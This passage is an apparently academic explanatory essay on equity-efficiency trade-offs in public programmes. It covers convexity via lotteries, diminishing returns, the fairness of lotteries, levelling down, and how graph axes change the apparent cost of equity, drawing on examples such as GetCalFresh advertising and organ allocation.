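Suppose GetCalFresh uses time-sharing, spending its whole budget on English advertisements four days out of five and on Spanish ones on the fifth. It will average 30.2 English and 5.0 Spanish applications a day, even if the cost per application rises steeply with spending, because each day it runs one of the two extreme policies. A daily lottery with a one-in-five chance of choosing the Spanish policy has the same effect on average.

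The same idea proves that the feasible set is convex when policies can be chosen at random. Let A and B be any two policies within the budget. On average, A gives the two groups outcomes *a*₁ and *a*₂, and B gives them *b*₁ and *b*₂. A third policy uses A with probability *p* and B otherwise.

1. The average outcome for group 1 is *pa*₁ + (1 − *p*)*b*₁, and for group 2 it is *pa*₂ + (1 − *p*)*b*₂.
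2. The third policy never overspends, because each time it does exactly what A or B would have done.
3. Its average outcomes are therefore in the feasible set. As *p* goes from 0 to 1, they cover the whole chord between A and B.
4. A and B were any two policies, so the feasible set contains the chord between any two of its points and is convex.

With lotteries allowed, the frontier can therefore never fall below a chord.

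The clinic that needs a 400-dollar vehicle could treat 100 people in town, 24 in the village, or 30 in town and 12 in the village. If the managers toss a coin each year to choose between the first two plans, they treat 50 people in town and 12 in the village per year on average. This dominates the shared plan on average, but each year one of the two places gets nothing.

The proof applies to averages, but some agencies report other measures, such as the median. If every request waits 2 days under one policy and 20 under another, a city that uses the first policy for 60 per cent of requests and the second for the rest has an average wait of 9.2 days but a median of 2.

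Time-sharing also requires that the days be alike and that one day's advertisements not affect another day's results. Fewer people search at weekends, so Koenecke and colleagues gave the two campaigns roughly equal shares of weekday and weekend hours. If GetCalFresh ran its Spanish advertisements only on Sundays, it would probably get less than a seventh of the result of running only Spanish advertisements all week. Someone who sees no advertisement on Monday may also search again on Tuesday, which would make a mixed schedule do better than the straight line predicts.

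An agency can also mix policies by tossing a separate coin for each person. This gives the same averages, but the agency may meet its budget only on average. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues allow this in their court-ride model, where the limit applies to expected spending per client. Suppose an office has 500 dollars and gives each of 100 clients a 50 per cent chance of a 10-dollar ride. It will overspend nearly half the time, and by more than 50 dollars about one time in seven. The problem shrinks as the number of clients grows. When all rides cost the same, the office can avoid it by drawing exactly 50 names from a hat, which keeps each client's chance at 50 per cent.

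### Diminishing returns

Agencies can often do better than the straight line by choosing whom to help within each group. Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, and a programme has 60 places. A place raises a person's chance of success by 0 to 0.6 in group A and by 0 to 0.4 in group B, with effects spread evenly over each range.

If the programme takes the best *n* candidates from group A, the first gains 0.6 and the last gains 0.6 − 0.006*n*. The average is halfway between, so the total gain is

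*n*(0.6 − 0.003*n*)

extra successes. For group B it is *n*(0.4 − 0.002*n*). Giving all 60 places to A therefore yields 25.2, and giving them all to B yields 16.8.

| Places for A and B | Gain in A | Gain in B | Total | Total on the chord | A's successes lost per extra success in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 0 | 25.2 | 0 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 0.6 |
| 44 and 16 | 20.6 | 5.9 | 26.48 | 22.96 | 1.0 |
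| 30 and 30 | 15.3 | 10.2 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 1.5 |
| 15 and 45 | 8.3 | 14.0 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.3 |
| 0 and 60 | 0 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 3.75 |

The highest total comes from a 44/16 split, and moving from there to an equal split loses 0.98 successes. The equal split still does slightly better than giving everything to A. Along the chord, however, the total falls from 25.2 when A gets everything to 21.0 at an equal split. Someone who used the chord would therefore put the loss from an equal split at 4.2 successes, more than four times too high, and would wrongly conclude that giving everything to A produces the highest total.

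The chord is so low because it corresponds to a less selective way of choosing people. For example, giving each of the 60 best candidates in each group a 50 per cent chance of a place yields a total of 21.0. The average gain per place is then 0.42 in A and 0.28 in B. Giving the places to only the best 30 in each group raises these averages to 0.51 and 0.34. If everyone in a group gained the same amount, who got the places would not affect the total, and the chord would be exact.

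The frontier's shape also changes how far apart people's preferred allocations are. Suppose one person values a success in B at 1.4 successes in A, and another values it at 1.6. On the chord, where the exchange rate is 1.5, the first would give every place to A and the second would give every place to B. On the real frontier, the first would give about 32 places to A and 28 to B, and the second would give about 28 to A and 32 to B, a difference of only four places.

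### A cautious estimate needs the right end points

When returns diminish, the straight line gives a conservative estimate of the outcomes between the two end points only if both end points are achievable. San Diego's all-Spanish end point appears to be scaled up from a much smaller campaign, which would overstate its outcomes if returns diminish.

Suppose each campaign's applications grow with its spending to the power 0.8, so that doubling the money brings in 74 per cent more. Starting from the 115-dollar campaign, an all-Spanish budget would bring in about 10 Spanish and 5 English applications a day instead of 13 and 7. The published line would then be too low up to about 8 Spanish applications a day and too high beyond that. At the 23 per cent target, or about 7 Spanish applications, GetCalFresh would get roughly 25 English applications, compared with 24 on the line. The power of 0.8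 is invented, but the example suggests that the line could be fairly reliable near the target and still exaggerate what a mostly Spanish budget could do.

### The chord in New York

The New York study has three policies, so a chord through the two extremes can be checked against the third. Measured by equity loss in the 2019 simulations, the balanced policy was

(0.825 − 0.447) / (0.825 − 0.426) = 0.95

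or 95 per cent of the way from the most efficient policy to the most equitable one. A chord between their efficiency losses, 0.800 and 0.902, would put the balanced policy at about 0.897, a rise of 12 per cent, but it was 0.808.

Liu and Garg explain that inequity often involves inefficiency, because long delays in one borough also add to the citywide total. Removing those delays improves both measures, so much of the equity can be gained with little loss of efficiency. Part of the bend may also come from the choice of axes, because one measures a gap between boroughs instead of a group's outcome.

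The other two years give a less tidy result:

| Year | Balanced policy: equity loss | Balanced policy: efficiency loss | Efficiency loss on the chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.447 | 0.808 | 0.897 |
| 2021 | 0.521 | 0.737 | 0.708 |
| 2022 | 0.495 | 0.665 | None |

In 2021 the balanced policy did worse than the straight line between the two extremes. The policy labelled most equitable beat both of the others on both measures that year, so the line did not represent a trade-off. In 2022 the balanced policy had an equity loss of 0.495, which was lower than at either extreme or any point on the line between them.

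The large gap in 2019 is probably overstated, because the search used that year's requests. Even so, the chord would have misled the department in all three years, and not always in the same direction.

The city also may not be able to reach the chord by switching between the two extreme policies. The losses are based on median waits, which don't average as the proof requires, and each policy would start with the queue left by the other.

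### Mixed budgets that do worse than the chord

Splitting a budget, unlike alternating between whole policies, can give results well below the chord. With the clinic's vehicle, an even split leaves 500 dollars for each place. The clinic treats 50 people in town, but after paying 400 dollars for the vehicle it can treat only 4 in the village. The midpoint of the chord is 50 people in town and 12 in the village. The same problem arises in any programme that has to hire a translator or open an office before it helps its first client, and a chord will overstate what moderate spending on the costlier group achieves.

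Two campaigns that run at the same time can also bid against each other, which could raise the cost of each application. Koenecke and colleagues avoided this by alternating the hours, so the end points don't include that extra cost. If it were 10 per cent, an 80/20 split would bring in 27.5 English and 4.5 Spanish applications instead of 30.2 and 5.0. GetCalFresh could avoid the extra cost by keeping the alternating hours and giving the English campaign four of every five blocks.

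Saturation can cause the opposite error. Suppose the clinic needs no vehicle and the village has only 20 sick people. An all-village budget treats those 20 and leaves 500 dollars unspent. A straight line from there to the all-town plan implies that treating each villager means treating five fewer people in town. The real number is 2.5, because the clinic can treat all 20 villagers and use the other 500 dollars to treat 50 people in town. So an agency should check that each extreme allocation is on the frontier before drawing a line from it.

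### Measuring a middle allocation

The simplest remedy is to try an allocation between the extremes and see where it falls. In the example with two groups, the total exceeds the chord by

0.005 × *n* × (60 − *n*)

where *n* is the number of places for group A. The error is largest at 30/30, where it is 4.5. If the agency measures that allocation and draws two shorter chords through it, the largest remaining error is about 1.1. (It could still draw the wrong conclusion. With measured totals of 25.2, 25.5 and 16.8, equal numbers would appear to give the highest total, and equity would look free when it really costs 0.98.)

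The best allocation to measure is usually the one the agency is thinking of adopting. For GetCalFresh, the straight line reaches the 23 per cent target when about 58 per cent of the budget goes to English advertisements and 42 per cent to Spanish ones. The line predicts 24.0 English applications a day at that split, but chance could move a 15-day average by up to about 2.5 either way. The invented 0.8 power gives 26.1, which is within that range, so two weeks might not be enough to tell a straight frontier from a curved one. Six weeks would narrow the range to about 1.5 either way.

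Even a short trial would show roughly what GetCalFresh's preferred split achieves, whatever the rest of the curve looks like. GetCalFresh has since moved to roughly this target, so its records should now contain much of this information.

### One waiting list with a lottery

Mixing policies is harder when people wait in a queue, as they do in New York. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) solves this problem for regions that share organs from deceased donors. In the model, patients and organs arrive at random, some patients drop out while waiting, and an organ is lost if no compatible patient is on the list.

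Okada first proves that every achievable combination of average results is either a mixture of fixed priority lists or worse than such a mixture. The proof assumes that there is only one type of organ, that every patient is equally likely to be compatible, and that all patients drop out at the same rate. Real transplant systems don't meet these conditions exactly, and Okada presents the model as a benchmark.

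In the main example, region 1 has plenty of organs for its patients and region 2 has few. Each region has patients who would gain 2 units from a transplant and patients who would gain 1. If the shared list ranks patients only by how much they gain, region 1 does worse than it would alone and has a reason to leave. The best arrangement that keeps region 1 from losing is a mixture of two lists, with weights of 0.511 and 0.489:

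| Priority | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Region 1, high gain | Region 1, high gain |
| 2 | Region 1, low gain | Region 2, high gain |
| 3 | Region 2, high gain | Region 1, low gain |
| 4 | Region 2, low gain | Region 2, low gain |

The two lists differ only in whether region 1's low-gain patients come before or after region 2's high-gain patients. Okada combines them into one permanent list by splitting region 1's low-gain patients into two tiers. When such a patient registers, a lottery puts them in the upper tier, ahead of region 2's high-gain patients, with probability 0.462. Otherwise they join the lower tier, behind those patients. Each organ then goes to the first compatible patient on the list, with no further lottery.

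The probability is 0.462 rather than 0.511 because patients in a smaller upper tier compete with fewer others in that tier. Moving 46 per cent of these patients up therefore gives the group as many transplants as using the first list 51 per cent of the time.

Individual patients' chances vary widely around the averages. Okada's formulas give a patient in the upper tier about a 35 per cent chance of a transplant, and a patient in the lower tier about 1 per cent. Together they average 17 per cent, compared with 26 per cent if region 1 had not shared its organs. Region 1 as a whole loses nothing, because its high-gain patients do better than before. Okada also calculates that the total gain would be 4.4 per cent lower if all four kinds of patient were guaranteed to do at least as well as without sharing.

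### Whether a fair chance is a fair share

Time-sharing and lotteries justify the straight line only if averages are the right thing to plot. Suppose two people each need a kidney and only one is available. A coin toss gives each person half a kidney on average, so a graph of average outcomes shows it midway between the extremes, where it looks like an equal division. But one person will get the kidney and the other will get nothing. Whether the coin toss belongs at that midpoint is therefore partly a moral question.

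The economist John Harsanyi argued that a planner should maximise the sum of people's expected well-being. Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967 with a case like this one, which *Fairness and risk attitudes* sets out as a choice between two plans:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fair plan | Person 1 gets the good | Person 2 gets the good |
| Unfair plan | Person 1 gets the good | Person 1 gets the good |

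If both people would benefit equally, the total is the same under both plans however the coin lands, so Harsanyi's planner has no reason to prefer either. Diamond thought the first plan was better because it gives person 2 a "fair shake". If he was right, adding up well-being leaves out the value of giving each person a fair chance.

A utilitarian can reply that the table leaves out part of the outcomes. Losing a fair draw is different from never having had a chance, and if unfair treatment is itself a harm, the second plan produces less well-being after all. *Fairness and risk attitudes* accepts that this is partly right, but notes that it doesn't settle how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether that can be done without contradiction. Under this reply, an agency that graphs transplants or treatments would also have to measure unfairness.

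The philosopher John Broome gives a different account of why the coin toss matters. He thinks fairness is about people's claims to a good, meaning what they are owed and not only how much they would benefit. When claims are equal, *Treating Broome Fairly* reduces his theory to the principle that equal claims should be treated equally. When claims differ in strength, fairness requires satisfying them in proportion. A kidney can't be divided, so Broome recommends a weighted lottery instead. If one person's claim is twice as strong as the other's, that person should have two chances in three of getting the kidney.

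James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that it is almost impossible to work out the right weights. Sharadin, in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, defends Broome against this objection. Difficulty in calculating the weights doesn't seem enough to refute Broome's theory, since fairness could require something that people can only estimate. But it is a practical problem for an agency, which would have to defend giving one patient a 60 per cent chance rather than 70.

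Broome also thinks that the fairness of a lottery can sometimes outweigh fairness in who actually gets the good. Lazenby (2014) argues in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries* that this is a mistake, and that a lottery's contribution to fairness matters only when choosing between options with equally fair outcomes.

The clinic with the vehicle illustrates why this disagreement matters. Suppose 200 people are sick in town and 80 in the village, and the clinic chooses patients at random within each place.

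| Plan | Chance for each town patient | Chance for each village patient | What happens in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared plan | 15% | 15% | 30 treated in town and 12 in the village |
| Coin toss between extremes | 25% | 15% | 100 treated in town or 24 in the village |

The coin toss gives townspeople a higher chance of treatment than the shared plan does, and gives nobody a lower one. Someone who thinks people have a claim only to a chance of treatment has little reason to prefer the shared plan, except that it gives both places the same chance. But if the village as a community has a claim to some treatment every year, the shared plan is fairer in outcome, and on Lazenby's view the coin toss can't make up for that. So the disagreement depends partly on whether groups have claims of their own or only their members do. A frontier between groups can't settle this, because its axes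 are the same either way.

The managers could also alternate the two extremes from year to year. This keeps the averages the same and prevents one place from losing several tosses in a row, but anyone in the village who falls ill in a town year and can't wait has no chance at all.

People can object to a lottery even when their claims are equal. *The equality of lotteries* (Saunders, 2008) discusses the public outcry when Brighton and Hove, in England, allocated school places by lottery. Saunders defends lotteries because they give each person an equal chance in place of an equal claim, and because they keep out unjust influences that an auction would let in. He also sees a reason to prefer an artificial lottery to a "natural" one, which may be biased. Time-sharing can be biased in the same way. If GetCalFresh always ran its Spanish advertisements at night, people's chances of seeing one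 would depend on their working hours. The researchers swapped the hours every day, which is much closer to a fair draw.

Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, agree that randomisation can be a source of fairness if fairness means that everyone deserves an equal chance. They note that a draw is fair only if neither applicants nor officials can manipulate it, and warn that random decisions can hurt the people who "win", such as borrowers who get loans they can't repay.

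The ethics of lotteries probably matters little for food-assistance advertising, since someone who misses an advertisement can search again or apply another way. It matters much more for Okada's patients, because the draw leaves some of them with almost no chance of a transplant from the day they register. The frontier uses only their average chance before the draw.

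## Whether the curve may include allocations that are worse for both groups

The clinic can treat the two groups more equally by holding a lottery or by helping fewer people. Suppose it treats 28 people in town and 28 in the village, which leaves 20 of its 1,000 dollars unspent, enough to treat two more patients in town. Treating them would hurt nobody, so (30, 28) dominates (28, 28). But it would create a gap of two patients between town and village, and someone who thinks gaps are bad in themselves may want to keep (28, 28) on the list. Philosophers call it levelling down when a gap shrinks because the better-off group loses and nobody gains.

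The Pareto frontier excludes the allocation (28, 28). The fairness-accuracy frontier, which Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Algorithm Design*, would include it, because a smaller gap between the groups counts there as an improvement in itself. If an agency shows people only one of these curves, it decides for them whether levelling down is worth discussing.

Readers can't always tell from the name "Pareto frontier" which curve they are looking at. Liu and colleagues define both curves and use the name only for the one that ignores fairness. Wilms and Heitz use it for a curve that has fairness as one of its axes. The New York frontier for tree inspections also has the gap between boroughs on one axis, so it could include a policy that serves every borough worse than another policy on the curve.

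### The fairest point on the Pareto frontier

Viviano and Bradic remove every dominated allocation and then pick the fairest of those that remain. They take this approach from the medical maxim "first do no harm", and argue that a health programme should not make everyone less healthy for the sake of fairness.

In the simplest example, a programme has places for only some of the people who want one, and unfairness is the gap between the two groups' average gains. If the programme treats nobody, both groups gain nothing and the gap is zero, so an agency that looked only at the gap could choose to do nothing. The two-step method rules this out, because the empty places could help someone. The clinic would have to choose between (30, 28) and (27, 29), which both have a gap of two.

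The most equal point on the Pareto frontier can still be far from equal. Suppose the nurse has time for only 20 village patients. The most equal allocation on the frontier is then 50 in town and 20 in the village, a gap of 30. The clinic could treat 20 in each place, but only by leaving 300 dollars unspent and 30 townspeople untreated.

The order of the steps matters. *Fair Policy Targeting* describes a planner who compares any two allocations by dominance and, if neither dominates, by fairness. Used on pairs, this rule can go round in a circle:

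- (30, 11) beats (10, 10) by dominance.
- (10, 10) beats (9, 20) because its gap is smaller.
- (9, 20) beats (30, 11) because its gap is smaller.

Viviano and Bradic assume that the planner's preferences are consistent, which rules out circular preferences. A real agency can avoid circular preferences by removing all dominated allocations before it compares gaps between the groups.

The medical maxim also overstates what the method guarantees, which is only that neither group could do better without the other doing worse. If the clinic now treats 100 people in town and moves to (30, 28), 70 townspeople lose their treatment, even though both allocations are on the frontier.

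### Awards for student entrepreneurs

Viviano and Bradic tried their method on the entrepreneurship programme, which can admit fewer than half of its applicants. The table shows the estimated percentage of each group who would work in a start-up under six admission rules. The last column is an average weighted by each group's share of applicants, of whom 26.6 per cent are women.

| How the planner picks the rule | Women | Men | All |
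|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 37.6 | 27.2 | 30.0 |
| Highest total, ignoring gender | 28.8 | 28.5 | 28.6 |
| Highest total, ignoring gender, and women must gain at least as much as men | 33.1 | 26.5 | 28.3 |
| Fairest on the frontier: least envy | 37.6 | 27.2 | 30.0 |
| Fairest on the frontier: lowest value of men's admission rate minus women's | 43.2 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Fairest on the frontier: smallest gap in admission rates, either way | 43.3 | 20.8 | 26.8 |

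(Envy here is how much each group would gain, on average, from having the other group's characteristics and the other group's admission rule.)

The rule that ignores gender but requires women to gain at least as much as men is worse for both women and men than the rule with the highest total. Ignoring gender lowers the women's figure from 37.6 to 28.8 per cent, and the requirement about gains raises it only to 33.1. A planner might adopt both conditions for fairness, so it is worth checking for dominance. However, the comparison assumes that the planner may use gender. Viviano and Bradic build binding legal limits into the feasible set, so if the law forbade using gender, the rule with the highest total would not be available and could not dominate any other rule.

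The choice of fairness measure matters as much as the choice of curve. Minimising envy gives the same results here as maximising the total. Compared with those results, minimising men's admission rate minus women's gets about 5 more women and 12 fewer men into start-ups. Minimising the gap between the two rates, whichever is higher, reduces the number of men by another 4 and increases the number of women by about 0.1.

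Only that tenth keeps the last rule from being dominated. With about 90 women in the data, it is far too small to distinguish from chance. Viviano and Bradic also had to stop their search for the fairest rules at a time limit. When the rules used a different set of characteristics (the interviewer's score and the rank of the applicant's school), the one with the smallest gap gave the same results as the one with the highest total. For the same programme and measure, equity therefore lowered the total by between zero and about 3 percentage points, depending on the characteristics used.

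### Scrubbers on power plants

*Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (Kim, Nethery and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to scrubbers, which remove at least 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide from a coal plant's smoke. Wind carries the smoke a long way, so one scrubber affects both rich and poor areas, and an agency can't choose to help only one of them.

The study used 2005 data on 459 plants and 2.2 million people in Medicare, the American health insurance programme that mainly covers older people. It compared the quarter of postal areas where poverty among Medicare members was highest with the rest. Fitting every plant with a scrubber would cost about 49 billion dollars. Nearly all the scrubbers would save lives, but the poorer areas would gain less. The fairest plans narrowed this gap but had a lower total benefit.

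Starting with no scrubbers, Kim and colleagues found no fair policy on the Pareto frontier at 10 per cent of the full cost, but found one at 12 per cent. When they kept the existing scrubbers and added to them, they needed 30 per cent. These thresholds are puzzling because, whatever the budget, some affordable plan is undominated, and one of the undominated plans has the smallest gap. Perhaps the cost limit and the frontier are separate conditions in their formula, so the search compared cheap plans with a frontier that only a larger budget could reach. If so, the thresholds don't rule out spending a small budget fairly.

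Kim and colleagues also examined the cost of protecting the better-off areas. A fair plan needed at least 30 per cent of the full cost to give those areas at least as much benefit as the total-maximising plan would at 20 per cent. It also left a wider gap than the fairest plan without this guarantee.

They write that their approach prevents one group from gaining while another is harmed, but Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee this. In their simulation, 99.6 per cent of scrubbers help one group and 3.9 per cent help the other. A plan with many scrubbers can harm the second group and still be on the frontier, because removing scrubbers would take away benefits from the first.

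### Counting a smaller gap as an improvement

Liang and colleagues study algorithms that make decisions about people in two groups, Red and Blue. Each group has an error, which is the average harm or inaccuracy of the decisions about its members, so lower numbers are better. An algorithm with errors *r* and *b* dominates one with errors *r*′ and *b*′, in their sense, if

*r* ≤ *r*′, *b* ≤ *b*′ and |*r* − *b*| ≤ |*r*′ − *b*′|

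with at least one of the three strictly smaller. Without the third condition, this would be ordinary Pareto dominance. Adding it makes dominance harder to achieve, so fewer allocations drop out and the frontier can be longer.

In one of their examples, half the people in each group should get a certain decision. A test identifies them perfectly in the Red group but is right only 60 per cent of the time in the Blue group. Using the test gives error rates of 0 per cent for Red and 40 per cent for Blue. Ignoring it means guessing, which gives 50 per cent for both. Using the test Pareto-dominates ignoring it, but ignoring it closes the gap. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the whole line from (0, 40) to (50, 50), and both groups' error rates rise from the first point to the second. Ignoring the test adds 60 points of error across the two groups and removes a 40-point gap, so it is the better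 choice only for someone who gives a point of the gap more than 1.5 times the weight of a point of error in either group.

Whether the curve has such a part depends on two algorithms, the best one for Red and the best one for Blue. The inputs are group-balanced if each group has the lower error under its own best algorithm. They are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both, as Red does with the test. Liang and colleagues prove that with balanced inputs the fairness-accuracy frontier is the same as the Pareto frontier. With skewed inputs it can continue past the point that is best for the group with the higher error, towards the smallest possible gap between the two errors. If the groups share one algorithm, both errors rise together along this extra part, so it slopes upwards on a graph of one against the other.

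With balanced inputs, any algorithm off the Pareto frontier can be replaced by one on it that is at least as fair. The proof lowers both groups' errors by the same amount until no further equal reduction is possible, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. If the result is still off the frontier, it lies beyond one of the frontier's two ends, where the error of the group that is behind can be lowered without raising the other's. This also narrows the gap. With skewed inputs the proof fails at one end, because the group whose error can be lowered there is already ahead, so lowering it would widen the gap.

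The published version, *Algorithm Design* (2026), states that reducing accuracy for both groups to increase fairness is justified if and only if the inputs are group-skewed. "Justified" here means that some preference in a broad class supports the reduction, and Liang and colleagues take no position on which of those preferences is right. The result for balanced inputs is more useful in an argument, because with such inputs even someone who cares mainly about the gap between the groups has no reason to make both worse off.

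Whether the curve includes such allocations also depends on how an agency measures the gap. Errors of 10 and 20 per cent have a ratio of 2, while errors of 20 and 32 per cent have a ratio of 1.6. An agency that compares ratios would call the second pair fairer, although both groups do worse and the difference between them is larger. Liang and colleagues show that using ratios makes the frontier larger.

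They also tested for skew in 48,784 patient records from Obermeyer's study of care costs, using models that predicted which patients would have the most chronic illnesses a year later. The model that was best for Black patients misjudged 4.2 per cent of them and 1.9 per cent of white patients, while the model best for white patients misjudged 4.9 per cent of Black patients and 1.8 per cent of white patients. Both models had a lower error rate for white patients, so the inputs are skewed towards that group. With one linear model for everybody, narrowing the gap mostly meant more mistakes about both groups. In a second set of records, from people with diabetes, the error rate was about 39 per cent for both women and men, and there was almost no trade-off.

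### What a shared budget changes

The hospital in Obermeyer's study automatically enrolled only the 3 per cent of patients with the highest risk scores. The calculation by Liang and colleagues has no such limit, so one group's gain does not reduce what the other receives.

This is clearest when the algorithm may use group identity. The agency can then choose a separate rule for each group, so any error possible for Red can be combined with any error possible for Blue. On a graph of the two groups' errors, the feasible set is a rectangle. One corner gives both groups their lowest possible error, so the Pareto frontier is that single point. The fairness-accuracy frontier runs from that corner along an edge of the rectangle, where the group with the higher error stays at its lowest possible error and the other group's error rises.

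With the test that works better for Red, the edge runs from (0, 40) to (40, 40), so reaching equality makes Red 40 points worse off and leaves Blue unchanged. A shared rule reaches equality only at (50, 50). A ban on using group identity can therefore make equality more harmful to both groups.

When places are limited, the groups compete for them. Liang and colleagues point out that their theorem still applies, but the frontier may no longer be a straight edge. Suppose each group has 100 people, half of whom need a place in a programme. The agency's records identify these people perfectly in the Red group. In the Blue group, the records flag 50 people, of whom 40 need a place. The agency makes an error when it refuses a place to someone who needs it or gives one to someone who doesn't. If it gives out no places, it makes 50 errors in each group. Each place given to a Red person in need removes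 one error, and each place given to a flagged Blue person removes 0.6 on average.

| Places | Best for Red (Red, Blue errors) | Best for Blue (Red, Blue errors) | Equal errors, at their lowest | Empty places at equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 and 20 | 0 and 20 | 20 and 20 | 20 |
| 90 | 0 and 26 | 10 and 20 | 20 and 20 | 10 |
| 60 | 0 and 44 | 40 and 20 | 27.5 and 27.5 | None |

With 100 places, both groups get every place they can use, and the only way to close the gap is to refuse places to Red people who need them. With 90, the agency can narrow the gap by moving places from Red to Blue, but Red is still ahead when Blue has all the places it can use. With 60, or any other limit of 80 or fewer, moving places is enough to close the gap. Even someone who cares only about the gap then has no reason to leave places empty, and the fairness-accuracy frontier is the same as the Pareto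 frontier.

The clinic's budget is scarce in the same way. Whichever place gets the whole budget comes out ahead. The clinic's two curves differ only because it can't treat part of a patient. But if the nurse has time for only 20 village patients, the town comes out ahead even if the village gets the whole budget, and the fairness-accuracy frontier continues from (50, 20) to (20, 20).

If the initial gap is so large that the whole budget can't bring the worse-off group level with the other, the inputs are skewed. But the agency can't narrow the gap by withholding help from the better-off group, which is already getting none. It would have to take away something that group had before.

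### The levelling-down objection

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known objection to levelling down in a lecture published in 1995. If inequality is bad in itself, then a world where some people are blind would become better in one way if everyone else went blind too. Many people find this impossible to believe, because nobody gains. The objection doesn't apply to people who oppose a gap for other reasons, for example because it came from an injustice or causes resentment.

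Larry Temkin, a philosopher who thinks inequality is bad in itself, rejects the objection's assumption that an outcome can't be better in any way unless it is better for someone. If the wicked lived better than the saints after death, many people would think it more just for the wicked to be worse off, even if the saints gained nothing. If justice can make an outcome better in one way without benefiting anyone, perhaps equality can too. Temkin doesn't conclude that anyone should be blinded, because equality is only one value and the loss of sight outweighs it. His reply shows that the egalitarian position is coherent, but a critic can accept the point about justice and still deny that equality works the same way.

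Someone who accepts Parfit's objection should use the Pareto frontier, and can still choose the most equal point on it. Someone who agrees with Temkin has a reason to look at the fairness-accuracy frontier, because some of the allocations that only it includes are better in one way. They may still never choose one of them. Liang and colleagues prove that every point on their frontier is best for someone who wants to minimise

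*ur* + *vb* + *g*|*r* − *b*|

for some positive weights *u* and *v* on the two groups' errors and some weight *g* on the gap, which may be zero. Suppose Red is ahead. Each extra point of error for Red adds *u* to this sum and narrows the gap by one point at most, which takes off no more than *g*. Levelling down can therefore pay only if *g* is larger than *u*. Someone whose *g* is above zero but below *u* thinks the gap is bad in itself and still always chooses a point on the Pareto frontier.

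Some people do seem to care enough about the gap to prefer a dominated allocation if it is more equal. Liang and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which 31 per cent of subjects chose such allocations. A graph of the Pareto frontier would leave these allocations out.

Some ways of pursuing equality avoid levelling down. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) discusses "leveling up", which means requiring a minimum result for every group instead of equal results. If the clinic must treat at least 20 people in the village, it has no reason to leave money unspent after reaching that number. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline for each group, and argues that this makes levelling down impossible. With a fixed budget, the baseline can also prevent changes that would help someone. If it is set at what each group gets now, a clinic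 that treats 50 people in town and 20 in the village can't move any money to the village, because it would then treat fewer people in town.

Computer scientists sometimes use "levelling down" for any loss to the better-off group, even when another group gains from it. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes losses that are unavoidable because a resource is limited from losses caused by how an agency enforces fairness. Parfit's objection applies only when nobody gains, so it doesn't count against moving money from the town to the village.

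An agency should also check that a dominated allocation helps nobody. If the clinic treats 28 people in each place and gives its last 20 dollars to a vaccination programme, the graph leaves out the people who gain from the vaccinations. Liang and colleagues mention doctors who want to remove race from medical predictions, even though they accept that including it makes the predictions more accurate for both groups. If using race also encourages a belief in inherent differences between races, removing it has a benefit that the error rates don't measure, and someone who accepts Parfit's objection could support removing it.

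## Axes, end points and what the picture holds fixed

The food-assistance frontier is based on two end points: 36 English and 3 Spanish applications a day, or 7 English and 13 Spanish. Depending on the axes, a graph of those points can make reaching Spanish speakers look expensive, cheap, or cheaper as GetCalFresh shifts more of its budget to them.

### Counts, shares and rates

Write *E* and *S* for the daily numbers of English and Spanish applications. Each extra Spanish application costs 2.9 English ones, so on a graph with one axis for each group the frontier is a straight line:

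*E* = 36 − 2.9(*S* − 3) = 44.7 − 2.9*S*

Koenecke and colleagues draw it differently. Their graph plots the total number of applications, *T*, against the share that comes from Spanish speakers, *p*. To get from one graph to the other:

1. The total is *T* = *E* + *S* = 44.7 − 1.9*S*.
2. Spanish applications are a share *p* of the total, so *S* = *pT* and *T* = 44.7 − 1.9*pT*.
3. Collecting the terms in *T* gives *T*(1 + 1.9*p*) = 44.7, and dividing both sides by 1.9 gives

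*T* = 23.5 / (*p* + 0.526)

This curve is steep on the left and flatter on the right. Its slope is −23.5 / (*p* + 0.526)². At the left end, where Spanish speakers make up 7.7 per cent of applicants, raising their share by one percentage point means about 0.65 fewer applications a day. At the right end, where they make up 65 per cent, it means 0.17 fewer.

At both ends, each extra Spanish application means 2.9 fewer English ones, which lowers the total by 1.9. Raising the share by a point takes about a third of a Spanish application at the left end but less than a tenth at the right, where the total is smaller and each applicant is a larger part of it.

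Raising the Spanish share from 7.7 to 23 per cent reduces the total by 7.9 applications a day, and raising it by the same amount again reduces the total by only 5.2. This difference comes from the arithmetic of percentages, but people who read the slope as the number of applications given up for equity could draw opposite conclusions from it. An opponent of parity could say that the first steps lose the most applications, and a supporter could say that it would be a pity to stop just as further steps begin to lose fewer.

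Shares also don't average the way counts do. If 80 per cent of the budget goes on English advertisements, the line predicts about 30 English and 5 Spanish applications, a Spanish share of 14 per cent. Averaging the shares at the two ends with the same weights gives 19 per cent. A straight line between the end points of the share graph would predict 33.9 applications at the 23 per cent target instead of 31.1. An agency can avoid this error by interpolating in counts and converting to shares afterwards.

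A third graph could show applications per 100,000 poor people in each group. Nearly half a million people in San Diego live below the poverty line. If the number is 500,000, and everyone who doesn't mainly speak Spanish at home counts as an English speaker, there are 115,000 Spanish speakers and 385,000 English speakers. An all-English budget brings in 9.4 applications a day per 100,000 English speakers and 2.6 per 100,000 Spanish speakers. An all-Spanish budget brings in 1.8 for English speakers and 11.3 for Spanish speakers.

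| What the axes show | What more equity costs |
|---|---|
| Applications from each group | 2.9 English applications for each Spanish one, everywhere |
| Total applications and Spanish share | 0.65 applications per percentage point at the left end, 0.17 at the right |
| Applications per 100,000 poor people in each group | 0.87 off the English rate for each 1 added to the Spanish rate, everywhere |

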